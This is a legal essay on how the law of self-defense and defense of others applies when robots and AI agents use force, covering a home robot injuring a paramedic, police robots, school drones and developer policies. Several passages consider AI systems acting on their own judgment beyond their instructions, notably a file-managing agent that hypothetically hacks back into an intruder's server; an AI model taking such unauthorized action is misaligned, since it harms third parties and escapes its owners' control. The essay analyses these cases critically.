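The law on defensive force depends on what "the actor" believed when using it. When an AI system uses the force, the person it protects may be unconscious, its owner may be absent, and its engineers may not know either of them. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot try it or ask what it believed. The law therefore has to either count some human's belief or accept something else in place of a belief.

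Suppose a woman buys a home robot for her father, who has epilepsy, and sets it to protect him. He has a seizure, a neighbor calls an ambulance, and a paramedic kneels over him and holds him to the floor. The robot's software classifies the scene as an assault. The robot shoves the paramedic, who falls and breaks a wrist.

A human rescuer who reasonably made the same mistake would have a defense in most American states. Under the older alter ego rule, the rescuer would have no defense, because the father had no right to fight off someone giving him lawful care. In the robot's case, whether there is a defense depends on whom the law treats as the rescuer.

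### The robot as the user's tool

The simplest approach treats the robot as a tool, like a walking stick. If the robot shoves someone, the shove is the user's act, and the user's belief decides the case. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, calls a version of this "perpetration-via-another". He treats the machine as an instrument and its programmer or user as the offender, just as an adult who gets a small child to steal is guilty of the theft.

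Hallevy is concerned with guilt, but whoever the act is attributed to should also be able to claim the defense. If the robot's blow counts as the user's own, the user can claim self-defense. The alter ego rule does not apply then, because there is no separate rescuer. So an awake user who orders the robot to push away someone he reasonably mistakes for an attacker would have a defense even in a state that kept that rule.

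The father, however, was unconscious. He had no belief about the paramedic, so he cannot prove self-defense, but he doesn't need to, because a prosecutor could not show that he did anything voluntarily during the seizure or meant to hurt anyone. He is not guilty under either rule, which is the right result for him, but it would be the same if the stranger had been a burglar who had knocked him out. When the user is unconscious and most needs protection, the tool approach does not distinguish a justified shove from a mistaken one.

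### The belief held at setup

Another possibility is to ask what the person who set up the machine believed when she did so. German-speaking lawyers have argued about this since 1826, when an Austrian court acquitted a farmer whose shotgun, wired to his stable door, had fatally wounded a thief. They call the subject "anticipated self-defense".

Early writers thought that a trap could not count as self-defense, since nobody is attacking when the owner sets it. Sommerlad answered in 1887 that the defense is complete only when the device goes off, and that the attack itself sets it off. Nearly all German writers now accept this, so they no longer see imminence as the main difficulty. The dispute has moved to necessity:

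- On the prevailing view, a court asks what a defender on the spot could lawfully have done. Whoever installed the device bears the risk that it does more than that, or that it hits someone who is not attacking.
- Kunz objected in 1984 that this imagines a defender with options nobody had. He would judge necessity when the owner installs the device, and he would require it to respond in stages, using a harsher measure only after a milder one has failed.
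- Schlüchter replied in 1998 that a court should not test imminence at one moment and necessity at another. She put more weight on the attacker, who has chosen the risk if he understands what the device will do and carries on.

Trentmann (2018), in *Digital antizipierte Notwehr*, took the debate on to a computer-controlled spring gun.

None of these theories would justify the shove, because the paramedic was not attacking anyone. German writers discuss a similar case in which a cyclist dies after leaning his bicycle against a fence that its owner has electrified to keep out thieves. The owner cannot claim self-defense, even if there was a warning sign that the cyclist did not see.

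In the United States, the daughter's liability would depend on the state. In states that follow the alter ego rule, she has only her father's rights, and he had no right to resist the paramedic. She therefore could not rely on her own belief, however sensible. The prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the crime, including intent. In *People v. Young*, Young's intent to strike the blow was enough. The daughter meant the robot to push people away from her father, but she would say she meant only attackers.

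Under the reasonable-belief rule, a jury would ask whether an ordinary careful person would have trusted this robot, in this home, to recognize an attack. The father's epilepsy makes that harder for her to show, because she knew that he might collapse and that a stranger might have to hold him. If she gave no thought to how the robot would react, she may have been negligent, and under the Model Penal Code she would then lose the defense to any charge that requires only negligence. Hallevy's "natural-probable-consequence" model applies a similar test to guilt, making a programmer or user answerable for an offense that he did not intend but should have foreseen.

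This approach fits the facts best when a machine acts alone, but it fits badly with statutes that require a belief that force is necessary on the present occasion. The daughter had a more general belief, that the robot would use force only when necessary. A court could treat that belief as meeting the requirement, but this would stretch the statute's words. A legislature could more cleanly amend the statute to include such beliefs.

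### The remote operator's belief

If an employee of a monitoring company watches through the robot's camera and orders the shove, a human acts and holds a belief at the right moment, so the ordinary law applies. In *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, Bigda likewise considers the remote-controlled robot that Dallas police used in 2016 legally no different from a handgun in an officer's hand. Bigda adds that existing law still requires a human to authorize any use of force.

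The alter ego rule would deny the operator a defense to assault no matter how convincing the picture on her screen was. Under the reasonable-belief rule, a jury would consider what she could see and what she did to find out more. The jury should expect more of her than of a bystander in a street fight, because she is in no danger and can zoom in on a uniform or ask through a loudspeaker what is going on. But the camera may not show the neighbor in the doorway who could have explained what was happening.

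The operator's role is less clear if the software proposes the shove and gives her two seconds to approve it while she watches thirty other homes. She is still formally the actor, but she has hardly formed a belief of her own. A court should ask whether she had the time and information to disagree. If she did not, most of the blame belongs to the company that organized her work this way.

### The machine's own assessment

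The most radical proposal is to substitute the machine's assessment for a belief and judge that assessment by a standard of reasonable performance. Hallevy's "direct liability" model, under which an AI system could itself commit a crime, supports this. If a machine can meet the definition of an offense, it seems only fair that it could also meet the definition of a defense. According to a review of his book *When Robots Kill*, Hallevy thinks criminal law could reach AI without major theoretical changes. But in the preface to a book on the subject, he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on these systems yet, though he calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the law's basic definitions change.

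Many lawyers deny that the definitions fit AI. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* finds that different theories of the criminal act agree that it results from self-reflection and free will. *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, Spilgies's (2026) review of Quarck's book on AI in German criminal law, reports that most books on the subject reject criminal liability for AI, both under present law and as a reform.

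Quarck disagrees, at least for a future AI with human-level abilities. He argues that makers, programmers and users who took the required care will usually escape conviction for negligence, because the law tolerates some risk from useful products. If a self-learning machine then hurts someone, nobody is guilty. He thinks this would erode public trust in the law, so he would punish the machine. Spilgies objects that this assumes without proof that the public would see a machine as something that can break the law, and that the same reasoning could justify punishing children. The objection is strong. Another author whom Spilgies cites proposes reprogramming, reparation and temporary shutdown as penalties for AI, but a regulator could order all of these without a conviction.

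A court could use a standard of reasonable performance to judge the people responsible for the robot without putting the robot on trial. It would ask whether a careful human guard with the same information would have shoved the paramedic. It would consider whether the robot's cameras picked up the uniform and the medical bag, and whether the robot gave any warning or asked any questions. If a careful guard would have made the same mistake, it is hard to see why the daughter should be guilty of a crime.

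Under the alter ego rule, the defense would fail if the father had no right to resist, however good the assessment was. The only person a court could convict might then be someone who had been careful throughout. The usual objection to the rule, that it punishes people with innocent minds, still applies when a robot uses the force, because the punishment would fall on a human.

### What the maker owes the paramedic

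The paramedic may care more about compensation than about a conviction, and civil law offers a better chance of it. A negligence claim could succeed against the daughter if she set up the robot carelessly, against the monitoring company, since employers are generally liable for employees' carelessness at work, or against the maker. Under American product liability law, an injured stranger can also sue the maker for defects in manufacture, design or warnings, just as the buyer can.

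Bigda describes a case in which a 300-pound security robot knocked down a toddler in a shopping mall because its sensors failed to stop it. The manufacturer, Knightscope, was clearly at fault, and it temporarily removed its robots from the mall. Bigda finds it hard to imagine who would be at fault if a robot used unnecessary force without malfunctioning.

The paramedic's case is of this kind, since the robot did what its makers built it to do. But design-defect law covers products that work as intended and still hurt people. The paramedic would argue that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Many people who want a protective robot are old or ill, so the maker should expect strangers to lift them, hold them down and cut off their clothes in an emergency. The robot could have been designed to speak before it pushed anyone. The maker would reply that a pause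 could be fatal in a real attack, and a jury would have to weigh the two risks. If the maker knew that the robot confused treatment with assault and did not tell buyers, the failure-to-warn claim would be easier to win.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. Under such a rule, an injured person could argue that a software update was defective.

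### May the user order force, or forbid it?

A user may order the robot to use only the force he could lawfully use himself. If someone has him by the throat, he can tell it to pull the attacker off. If he sends it to hit a neighbor who has insulted him, he commits an assault. German law treats an order to a dog the same way. According to teaching notes from the Universität Bonn, an owner who sets a dog on someone carries out an "attack" in the legal sense, but a dog that bites on its own initiative does not. Because a user can commit an assault through a robot, its maker has good reason to build it to refuse some orders.

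The law is more complicated when the user forbids force. The prevailing German view, unlike the Model Penal Code, bars a helper from defending someone who has freely refused help. Even under the Code, the user's consent sometimes means there is no unlawful force to defend him against, as in a boxing match. A robot that stops when its user tells it to will usually be acting lawfully under both systems. But an attacker with a knife can make his victim say "stand down". That refusal is not free, and software that relies only on the words cannot detect the coercion.

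When the user is unconscious, the law has to presume what he would want. It generally presumes that an unconscious patient consents to emergency treatment, which is why the paramedic may hold the father down. A protector would also presume that he wants help against attackers. The robot acted on the second presumption and interfered with the treatment that the first one allows. Someone who wants a paramedic's help does not want to be defended against the paramedic, so presumed consent could not support the shove.

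The father can accept risks to himself in advance, such as a bruise if the robot drags him away from danger. He can also choose a setting that never allows the robot to touch anyone, and change his mind later. But he cannot consent on the paramedic's behalf, and his contract with the maker does not bind the paramedic. Even on Schlüchter's theory that people may choose a risk, the target has to know about the danger and choose it freely, and a paramedic hurrying in to treat a patient has done neither.

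A private guard without police powers has no more right to use force than a passer-by, and his client cannot give him any more. The same limit should apply to a robot that somebody buys for protection. But the law can leave so much to a guard's judgment partly because he can refuse an unlawful order and answer to a court for what he believed. A robot's recording of what happened may be better evidence than a guard's memory, but it cannot take responsibility for the decision. A guard's powers are therefore a sensible upper limit for a robot, which should not necessarily have all of them. Bigda expects buyers to want security robots that can detain suspects, but thinks the robots probably could not do so without new legislation unless a human directed them.

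### When people may use force against a robot

The paramedic may want to stop the robot before it strikes again. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) that a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself as a human does. Destroying it can therefore be a proportionate response to a threat that would not justify seriously injuring a person. The paramedic could break the robot's arm with an oxygen cylinder to avoid another shove.

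German law reaches the same result under different rules. Only human conduct counts as an attack, so force against a robot acting on its own falls under the rules on dangerous things. These allow a person to damage a thing if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. If somebody is using the robot as a weapon, the ordinary right of self-defense applies.

The robot has no matching claim against the paramedic. Self-defense protects a person from harm to his body or liberty, and damage to a machine is a loss to its owner. Cooney and colleagues exclude robots that defend only themselves from their study of "robot self-defense" because people can repair or replace a robot. The robot may use no more force to protect itself than its owner could use to protect any other property. But if an attacker smashes the robot to reach its user, keeping the robot working is part of protecting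 a person.

Most encounters with robots will be less clear than a physical attack. Froomkin and Colangelo, in *Self-Defense Against Robots*, take it as obvious in most cases that people may use force against such an attack, and they concentrate on robots that trespass, spy, or merely seem threatening. In American law, whether force is justified usually depends on what a reasonable person would think. Few people know what a given robot can do, so someone may reasonably fear a harmless one. Froomkin and Colangelo propose banning armed robots and requiring other robots to make their capabilities clear. They also argue for a broad right to defend one's privacy by force.

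Zhu and colleagues describe how such a fear could arise on a sidewalk. A delivery robot follows a tired woman home at night, at a distance its software treats as polite, and then speeds up to pass her. She thinks something is stalking her and kicks it over. The researchers think both behaved reasonably. People can read each other's movements more reliably. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man who had kicked another man stepped back, and the court held that this revived his right to defend himself because anyone would understand it as a withdrawal. No gesture by a robot has such a settled meaning, so Zhu and colleagues think the standard for using force against one should be lower.

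If a protective robot advances on a bystander because its software has misidentified him as an attacker, he may lawfully hit it. The software may then treat the blow as confirmation that he is dangerous. A robot that could not allow for the possibility that its own mistake had provoked the blow would escalate the conflict.

### Is there a right to a robotic bodyguard?

Some American writers have looked for a legal basis for robotic defenders in the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Terzian (2013) makes two arguments in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, one of which concerns the word "arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court referred to "bearable arms", which some readers take to mean weapons that can be carried in the hands. Terzian finds little constitutional basis for that restriction. He accepts that robotic weapons are not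 yet "arms", but sees no legal obstacle to their becoming so.

Terzian also argues that a right covers the activities that make it useful. In *Ezell v. City of Chicago* (2011), a federal appeals court protected training at firing ranges because a right to own a gun means little without a chance to practice. Terzian thinks the Second Amendment also includes a right to employ a bodyguard, whether human or robot.

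Szymanski (2021) tests a more specific version of the claim in "Gunba Control". He considers a drone that guards the outside of a home, an armed robot dog for use in public, and an armed robot that stays indoors. He concludes that a semi-autonomous home robot could conceivably receive protection. The limit to the home is understandable, since *Heller* was about a handgun kept at home.

Opponents have several replies. Popular Science's *Fear Not The Drone Apocalypse* denies that drones are a protected class of arms and notes that states regulating drones have barred people from arming them. Courts also exclude "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and an armed household robot is certainly unusual. *From Muskets to Machine Guns?* (2026) argues that this exclusion has no historical basis, which would help Terzian if judges agreed. But since 2022 the Supreme Court has tested gun laws against the country's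 historical tradition, and New Jersey banned guns rigged to fire by a string in 1771, which would give a state defending a ban on autonomous armed robots a better precedent than most.

More fundamentally, a right to own a weapon does not include a right to use it on anyone in particular. In *A Right to Bear Firearms but Not to Use Them?*, Robinson (2009) argues that as less-lethal weapons improve, the ordinary requirement of necessity will make it unlawful to fire a gun in more and more situations. The argument is even stronger for a robot, which will seldom need to shoot if it can block a doorway or hold an attacker's arm. Even if Terzian is right about the Constitution, the owner of an armed robot could still be guilty when it fired. His argument about bodyguards has the same limit, because a client's right to hire a guard does not give the guard a right to hit people.

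### Agents that act only in software

Many AI agents have no body and act only through computers. Suppose an agent managing a user's files detects an intruder copying them. It could "hack back" by breaking into the intruder's server and deleting the copies. The law on defense of others does not cover this, because it justifies force against a person to stop unlawful force against another person, and neither the theft nor the reply involves force against anyone's body. The Model Penal Code's rule on defending property does not apply either, because it covers only land and tangible, movable things.

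Computer-crime law applies instead. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally break into other people's computers to take information or cause damage, and it contains no exception for victims who strike back. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to create a limited exception, but neither passed. Caution is justified because intruders often work through hijacked computers, so the server that an agent attacks may belong to a hospital. The agent would then make the same mistake as a rescuer who misjudges who is attacking whom, except that the intruder caused it deliberately.

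A user who orders the agent to break in has used it as a tool and can be guilty himself. If he only told it to protect his files, a prosecutor would have to show that he intended the break-in, and the argument would depend, as it did for the daughter, on what he knew when he set the agent up. The agent can take other steps without this risk, such as locking the user's accounts, cutting the connection and saving a record for the police.

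The hardest case would be an intrusion that threatens someone's life, such as an attack on a networked insulin pump. If disabling the attacker's server were the only way to stop the attack, the user's best argument would probably be the general "choice of evils" defense, which can excuse a lesser harm done to avoid a greater one. The user would have to show that disconnecting the pump would not have been enough.

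## What are protective machines allowed to do today?

A human operator chose the moment and the target in nearly every known case of a machine using force on someone outside a war. Most of these machines belonged to police departments, but companies now offer similar ones to schools and homeowners. Few laws mention them. What they may do depends mainly on police policies, ordinary criminal law and rules their makers set for themselves.

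### Dallas and San Francisco

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas, wounded several more and took cover in a college building. He told negotiators that he had planted bombs in the city. When the talks broke down, officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. According to *Policing Police Robots*, American police had never before deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that a grand jury later found the killing justified.

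The officers improvised the plan in less than twenty minutes, according to the Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), and body-camera video shows them discussing a spare robot in case the one they had chosen broke down. Some critics thought they should have waited, because Johnson was cornered and away from the public. The newspaper's editor at the time replied that a man who claimed to have explosives endangered any officer who came near. This dispute is about imminence and necessity, and the robot weakens the editor's argument, because officers are in less danger while they wait if a machine can approach in their place.

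The police chief said he would do the same again, and in 2023 the department had still not ruled it out. Other departments did not follow. The Observer attributes this partly to cost, since bomb robots in two nearby cities were priced between $160,000 and $280,000, and few standoffs would justify blowing one up. Small drones are much cheaper, so price may not discourage the practice for long.

San Francisco came close to adopting a policy that let police use robots carrying explosives. A new California law required police departments to seek public approval for military-style equipment, and on November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow the robots. According to Har and Lauer (2022), *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, officers could use them this way only when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The San Francisco Police Department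 said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it owned no armed robots and did not plan to put guns on any. It wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building and disable or disorient an armed person inside. Trained officers would steer the robot, and only the chief or one of two other senior commanders could authorize a potentially deadly use.

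The department classed such a charge as "intermediate" force, which would move up a level if it caused serious injury or death. This classification is odd because a bomb would normally count as deadly force under the Model Penal Code even if the target was unhurt.

A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed their decision. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) quotes supervisor Dean Preston, who wanted the city to reduce police use of force and not give officers "new tools to kill people." Tightening the conditions in the first version would not have satisfied him, since they were already close to those for defense of others. The policy that the San Francisco Police Department (2023) put into effect in January states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

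This sentence does not rule out milder force, and it applies only to robots, which the policy defines as remotely controlled machines that operate on the ground. The board later approved a separate policy for drones, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Oakland's police had asked for robots armed with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

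### Gas, claws and magnets

American police have used robots for milder force, though rarely. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot with a claw to take a gun from a barricaded man. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. Officer.com's *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that a SWAT team in Sacramento County disarmed a suspect with a magnet carried by a drone.

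Humans directed the force in all three operations, but they have different implications for a protective machine. Taking away a weapon ends the threat with little or no physical harm to the attacker. If it works, it easily passes the test of necessity, because it is hard to imagine a milder way to stop an armed man. Driving a heavy robot onto someone is much harder to control, because the operator cannot feel how much weight is on the person's chest. The Wyoming case of the six-minute chokehold shows how restraint can kill.

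Some robots called autonomous can move by themselves but use force only on a person's command. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes autonomy as a spectrum. An operator may steer every movement, choose a destination and watch in case they need to take over, or assign a general task such as a patrol and leave the robot to do it. The same robot may work in all these ways at different times. China's AnBot, which Joh described in *Policing Police Robots*, can patrol independently, but it uses its electric riot-control tool and its arm for grabbing people only when a remote operator gives the command.

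American patrol robots generally carry no weapons. In 2023, New York City tested a 400-pound robot in the Times Square subway station that had cameras and a button for summoning help. Observers noted that it seldom left its charger or went anywhere without a human escort. The city did not bring it back after the trial.

Police drones are spreading much faster, mostly as flying cameras. Chula Vista, California, began sending them to emergency calls in 2018, and they had answered more than 16,000 by the time Isaacs and colleagues wrote. Hundreds of departments have cleared a necessary hurdle to starting similar programs, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026). These drones can protect people by giving officers better information. If a department with such a program later decided to use force from the air, it would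 already have aircraft and pilots.

### Drones for stopping school shooters

In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced that it was developing a drone armed with one. The drones would wait in school ceilings, inside housings like smoke detectors, until a trained pilot flew them by remote control (Barrett, 2022). The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, compared them to sprinklers. He told Police Magazine that the only viable response to a mass shooter today is "another person with a gun", and he thought a non-lethal drone would be faster and more humane. The rules he proposed for such machines required humans to make every decision to use force and to take responsibility for it.

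Members of the company's AI ethics board resigned over the announcement. They wrote that they felt the same urgency about mass shootings, but that there were "far less harmful alternatives." Smith then paused the program. In a statement carried by Government Fleet, he called the drone "an idea, not a product."

Isaacs and colleagues reported in 2023 that Axon had made clear the idea was still an option. Axon had also acquired a firm that sells a "sound distraction system" for drones, which fires five blasts of 165 decibels each. A handgun shot measures about 140 decibels, and because the scale is logarithmic, each blast is roughly 300 times as intense. DroneLife (2025) reported that Axon was offering police SWAT teams an indoor drone from the same product line for scouting buildings before they enter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was still citing the pause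 on the Taser drone in June 2026.

Campus Guardian Angel, a smaller company based in Austin, has gone further. It keeps drones in locked charging boxes inside schools and flies them from a control room at its headquarters. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026) describes drills in which the drones reached 50 miles an hour indoors. They can dazzle a gunman with lights, sound sirens, fire powder-filled projectiles or ram him hard enough to knock over a boxing dummy. The service costs about $8 per student each month. The company expected to have its system running in three Florida schools by the end of March 2026, and EFF reported in June that the company would run pilot programs in Florida and Georgia that fall.

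Humans control the drones' use of force, but they are private employees who have no police powers and may be a thousand miles away. A pilot who rams a gunman would rely on the ordinary law of defense of others, which allows far more than a collision with a drone against someone who is shooting children. The pilot would have difficulty recognizing the gunman, because plainclothes officers and armed guards may also be running through the school's halls with guns drawn. A pilot who sees them through a fast-moving camera is in much the same position as Young was when he came upon two detectives making an arrest. It helps if the company's staff have time to investigate a teacher's report before the drones act.

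EFF doubts that the drones would work because the online demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, while a real gunman moves, shoots back and has people around him. If he fires at a drone, his bullets may hit students fleeing behind it. The objection is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against what the gunman would do if nobody distracted him. A tool that works half the time could still save lives during a massacre, but in a false alarm the drones would be the only danger in the building.

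### Cameras that shoot and cars that stop

PaintCam Eve, a home security camera advertised by the Slovenian company OZ-IT in 2024, is the clearest example of a consumer product designed to use force by itself. It fires paintballs or tear-gas pellets. According to its promotional material, the camera would recognize the faces of family and friends, warn a stranger to leave, and open fire if he stayed. On the automatic setting, software would decide whether to fire, not the owner.

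This is in effect a spring gun with face recognition and milder ammunition. The spoken warning would help its owner under the Model Penal Code's rule on devices, but the risk of serious injury would count against him. Paintballs can blind people, and a device that follows faces might easily hit one. Face recognition is also a poor way to recognize an attack, because it sorts people into known and unknown, and most unknown people at a front door are harmless.

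Robotaxis, by contrast, won't use force even when a passenger might want them to. In September 2024, two men stepped in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and asked the woman riding alone inside for her phone number. The car stopped, as its designers intended, and she had to sit there until they left. Waymo responded that riders can reach its support staff at any hour and that the staff work with the police. The company says its remote workers can respond to a car's requests for information and suggest a route, but do not drive it themselves. So neither the passenger nor the employee she calls can make the car push past people blocking it.

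The rule was right in her case, because a two-ton car can easily kill and the men had done nothing to justify deadly force. A human driver would not have been entitled to run them over either, but he might have reversed, sounded the horn or steered around them. Robotaxi operators should consider these measures first. If the men had been smashing the window to get at her, a human driver with no other way out could lawfully have driven at them, but a car that always stops for pedestrians would still have stopped.

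An exception to that rule would also be dangerous. Robotaxis spend far more time near people who are crossing the road, begging or arguing than near people who are attacking their passengers, so even a small error rate in telling them apart could injure more people than the exception saved. Crowds have also vandalized and burned empty robotaxis, in San Francisco in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025. Driving into people would not be justified in those cases, because only property is at risk.

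### What lawmakers have proposed

Since 2018, US federal law has barred anyone from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorizes it, although the agency does not regulate flights inside buildings. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says many Americans are realizing they have no laws to protect them from armed police drones and robots. The sponsor of North Dakota's law on police drones wanted to forbid all weapons, but according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry had the text changed at the last minute to permit "less lethal" ones.

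EFF, where Guariglia works, had set out its position in June 2026. It wants any ban to cover both drones and ground robots, since a rule on one would push departments towards the other. It also wants the ban to cover every kind of bodily harm, including pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and "kinetic strikes", meaning hitting people with the machine itself. EFF says cities should not buy weaponized machines, and it considers San Francisco's policy too narrow to be a model.

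State and city bills have varied in whom they bind and what they forbid. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) supported a New York City bill, applying only to the police, that would have banned armed robots and any use of a robot that was substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a 2025 state bill that would stop private citizens, but not the police, from arming robots. A Montana proposal from the same period would have bound both.

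In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made it an offense for anyone, including the police, to make, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He supported sensible restrictions but argued that officers sometimes need remotely operated robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force (Police Magazine, 2024).

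A 2023 Massachusetts bill bears most directly on robotic bodyguards because it covered more than armed robots. It would have banned the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for defense contractors and police bomb squads. According to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*, it would also have stopped the police and others from using any robot to threaten or physically restrain someone. The ACLU of Massachusetts and Boston Dynamics, which makes a four-legged robot that many police departments use, supported the bill, but it did not pass. Under its terms, it would have been illegal to use an unarmed household robot to hold an attacker's arm until the police arrived, even if nobody was hurt.

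### Should a robot be allowed to push anyone?

The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, has proposed a moratorium on police using robots to apply force. The project's Max Isaacs told Governing that weaponizing a robot might someday be appropriate but that "the evidence isn't there" yet. The group's recommended policy prohibits lethal and non-lethal force. It allows a robot to touch people only in certain circumstances, such as to protect them during a search and rescue. It also requires a human to oversee and be accountable for the robot's interactions with people.

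Under this policy, a robot protecting its user could drag the user out of danger but could not shove the person causing it. The distinction makes sense because a mistaken rescue usually leaves the user bruised or annoyed, while a mistaken shove injures a stranger who never agreed to have the robot around. The policy would also allow actions without contact, such as locking a door, sounding an alarm or filming. These would be enough in many attacks, but not when the attacker already has the user by the throat.

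A New York State bill pending in 2025 went further and would have covered unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury." Read literally, that describes almost every machine heavy enough to be useful. To prevent the harshest interventions, a ban this wide would also rule out the mildest. It might even have prevented an operation like the one in Sacramento County, since pulling a gun out of someone's hand can hurt the hand or set off the gun.

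In 2021, EFF argued for a wide ban on armed robots. It said police acquire tools for extreme emergencies and then use them for ordinary work. Its example is the cell-site simulator, a phone-tracking device that came from foreign battlefields and that American police later used to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. EFF added that an officer on the scene usually has better information and more chances to calm things down than one looking at a laptop miles away, who may also feel less empathy for the person on the screen. It also warned that hackers could take over an armed robot. EFF would forbid armed robots even in a case like Dallas, because it believes police would go on to use them in less extreme cases.

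The history of police robots gives this argument mixed support, and a prediction of gradual spread seems better founded for tear gas than for bombs. Seven years after Dallas, no other department routinely used robots to kill people with explosives. Less-lethal force did become more ordinary, and in 2024 a governor vetoed a ban on the ground that police agencies "sometimes use" robots in this way.

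Those who would allow some force can point out that a robot is expendable. Police officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives, and an officer who sends in a robot has less reason to. He can talk through its loudspeaker, wait, and try a milder method that would be too risky in person, such as grabbing the gun. This is a strong argument for using robots in standoffs, and it supports limited force such as disarming someone. It supports deadly force much less well, because the robot's main advantage is that it gives people time to avoid killing. San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, defended lethal robots as a last resort against mass violence, a situation that is possible but rare.

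All of this debate concerns the police, who already have special powers and face constitutional limits on their use of force. Lawmakers have paid less attention to private machines. Most places have no statute on whether an unarmed home robot may push a burglar away from its owner, so the general law on assault and defense of others applies.

### What robot makers promise

There is little law on this, so much depends on the manufacturers. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Agility Robotics and China's Unitree, pledged in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments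 use for defense and law enforcement.

Boston Dynamics backs its promise with its terms of sale, which, according to the ACLU of Florida, forbid customers to arm its machines and take away the license of those who do. But Ghost Robotics, a competitor that did not sign the letter, has built a robot dog that carries a rifle and has marketed it to the military.

Companies can also change their promises about arming drones. Skydio supplies fleets of drones to American police departments, and many people believed that it would not let the military arm its drones. In June 2026, EFF quoted its chief executive, Adam Bry, as saying that Skydio had "gotten some things wrong" and that it was misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban such uses. Bry was answering a question about soldiers, but EFF concluded that whether American police arm drones now depends more on companies' ethical commitments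 than on laws, and that seems right.

Even if every company kept the pledge, protective machines could still use force without weapons, because the pledge covers only weapons. The robot in Lubbock pinned a man with its own weight. A humanoid robot strong enough to lift an old man out of the bath is also strong enough to break a visitor's arm without a weapon attached.

### What AI developers' rules cover

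Companies that make AI models also publish rules, which matter more as robot makers use these models to interpret scenes and choose actions. The rules are strictest about weapons. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers to use its model, Claude, to produce or design weapons or "other systems designed to cause harm" to people. A company that used Claude to help build an armed bodyguard robot would breach this policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, so it would also cover a robot that fired a weapon while directed by an OpenAI model. Neither weapons ban specifies what physical force an unarmed robot may use.

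In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Its separate policy for generative AI still prohibits users from promoting or facilitating violence with the tools.

The documents are more cautious about intervening to protect someone than the law is for people. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but its role should place many limits on intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. The constitution's absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, restrict Claude's own actions without giving it the goal of stopping other people by any means available. However, Claude should always refer users to emergency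 services when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise tells them not to take up goals of their own, and gives vigilantism as an example. If a user orders a robot to pull an attacker off him, obeying is not vigilantism, because he gave the instruction. But if he is unconscious and has left no instruction, a model that followed this rule strictly would have little basis for using force on his behalf, though it could still call for help.

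The most explicit rules for robots come from Google DeepMind, which in 2024 described AutoRT, a system that used AI models to pick tasks for a group of robots in its offices. AutoRT had a "robot constitution" based partly on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The system was supposed to reject tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The robots stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a set limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. AutoRT's version kept the ban on injury but dropped the part about inaction, so a robot following it may not hurt an attacker but may let the attack continue.

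## Is it morally permissible for a machine to defend someone by force?

A robot cannot obey Asimov's original first law when someone attacks its user and the only way to stop the attacker is to harm him. Hurting the attacker breaks the law's ban on injuring a human being, and holding back breaks its ban on letting one come to harm through inaction. An order from the user would not resolve the conflict, because Asimov's second law requires robots to obey people only when doing so does not conflict with the first.

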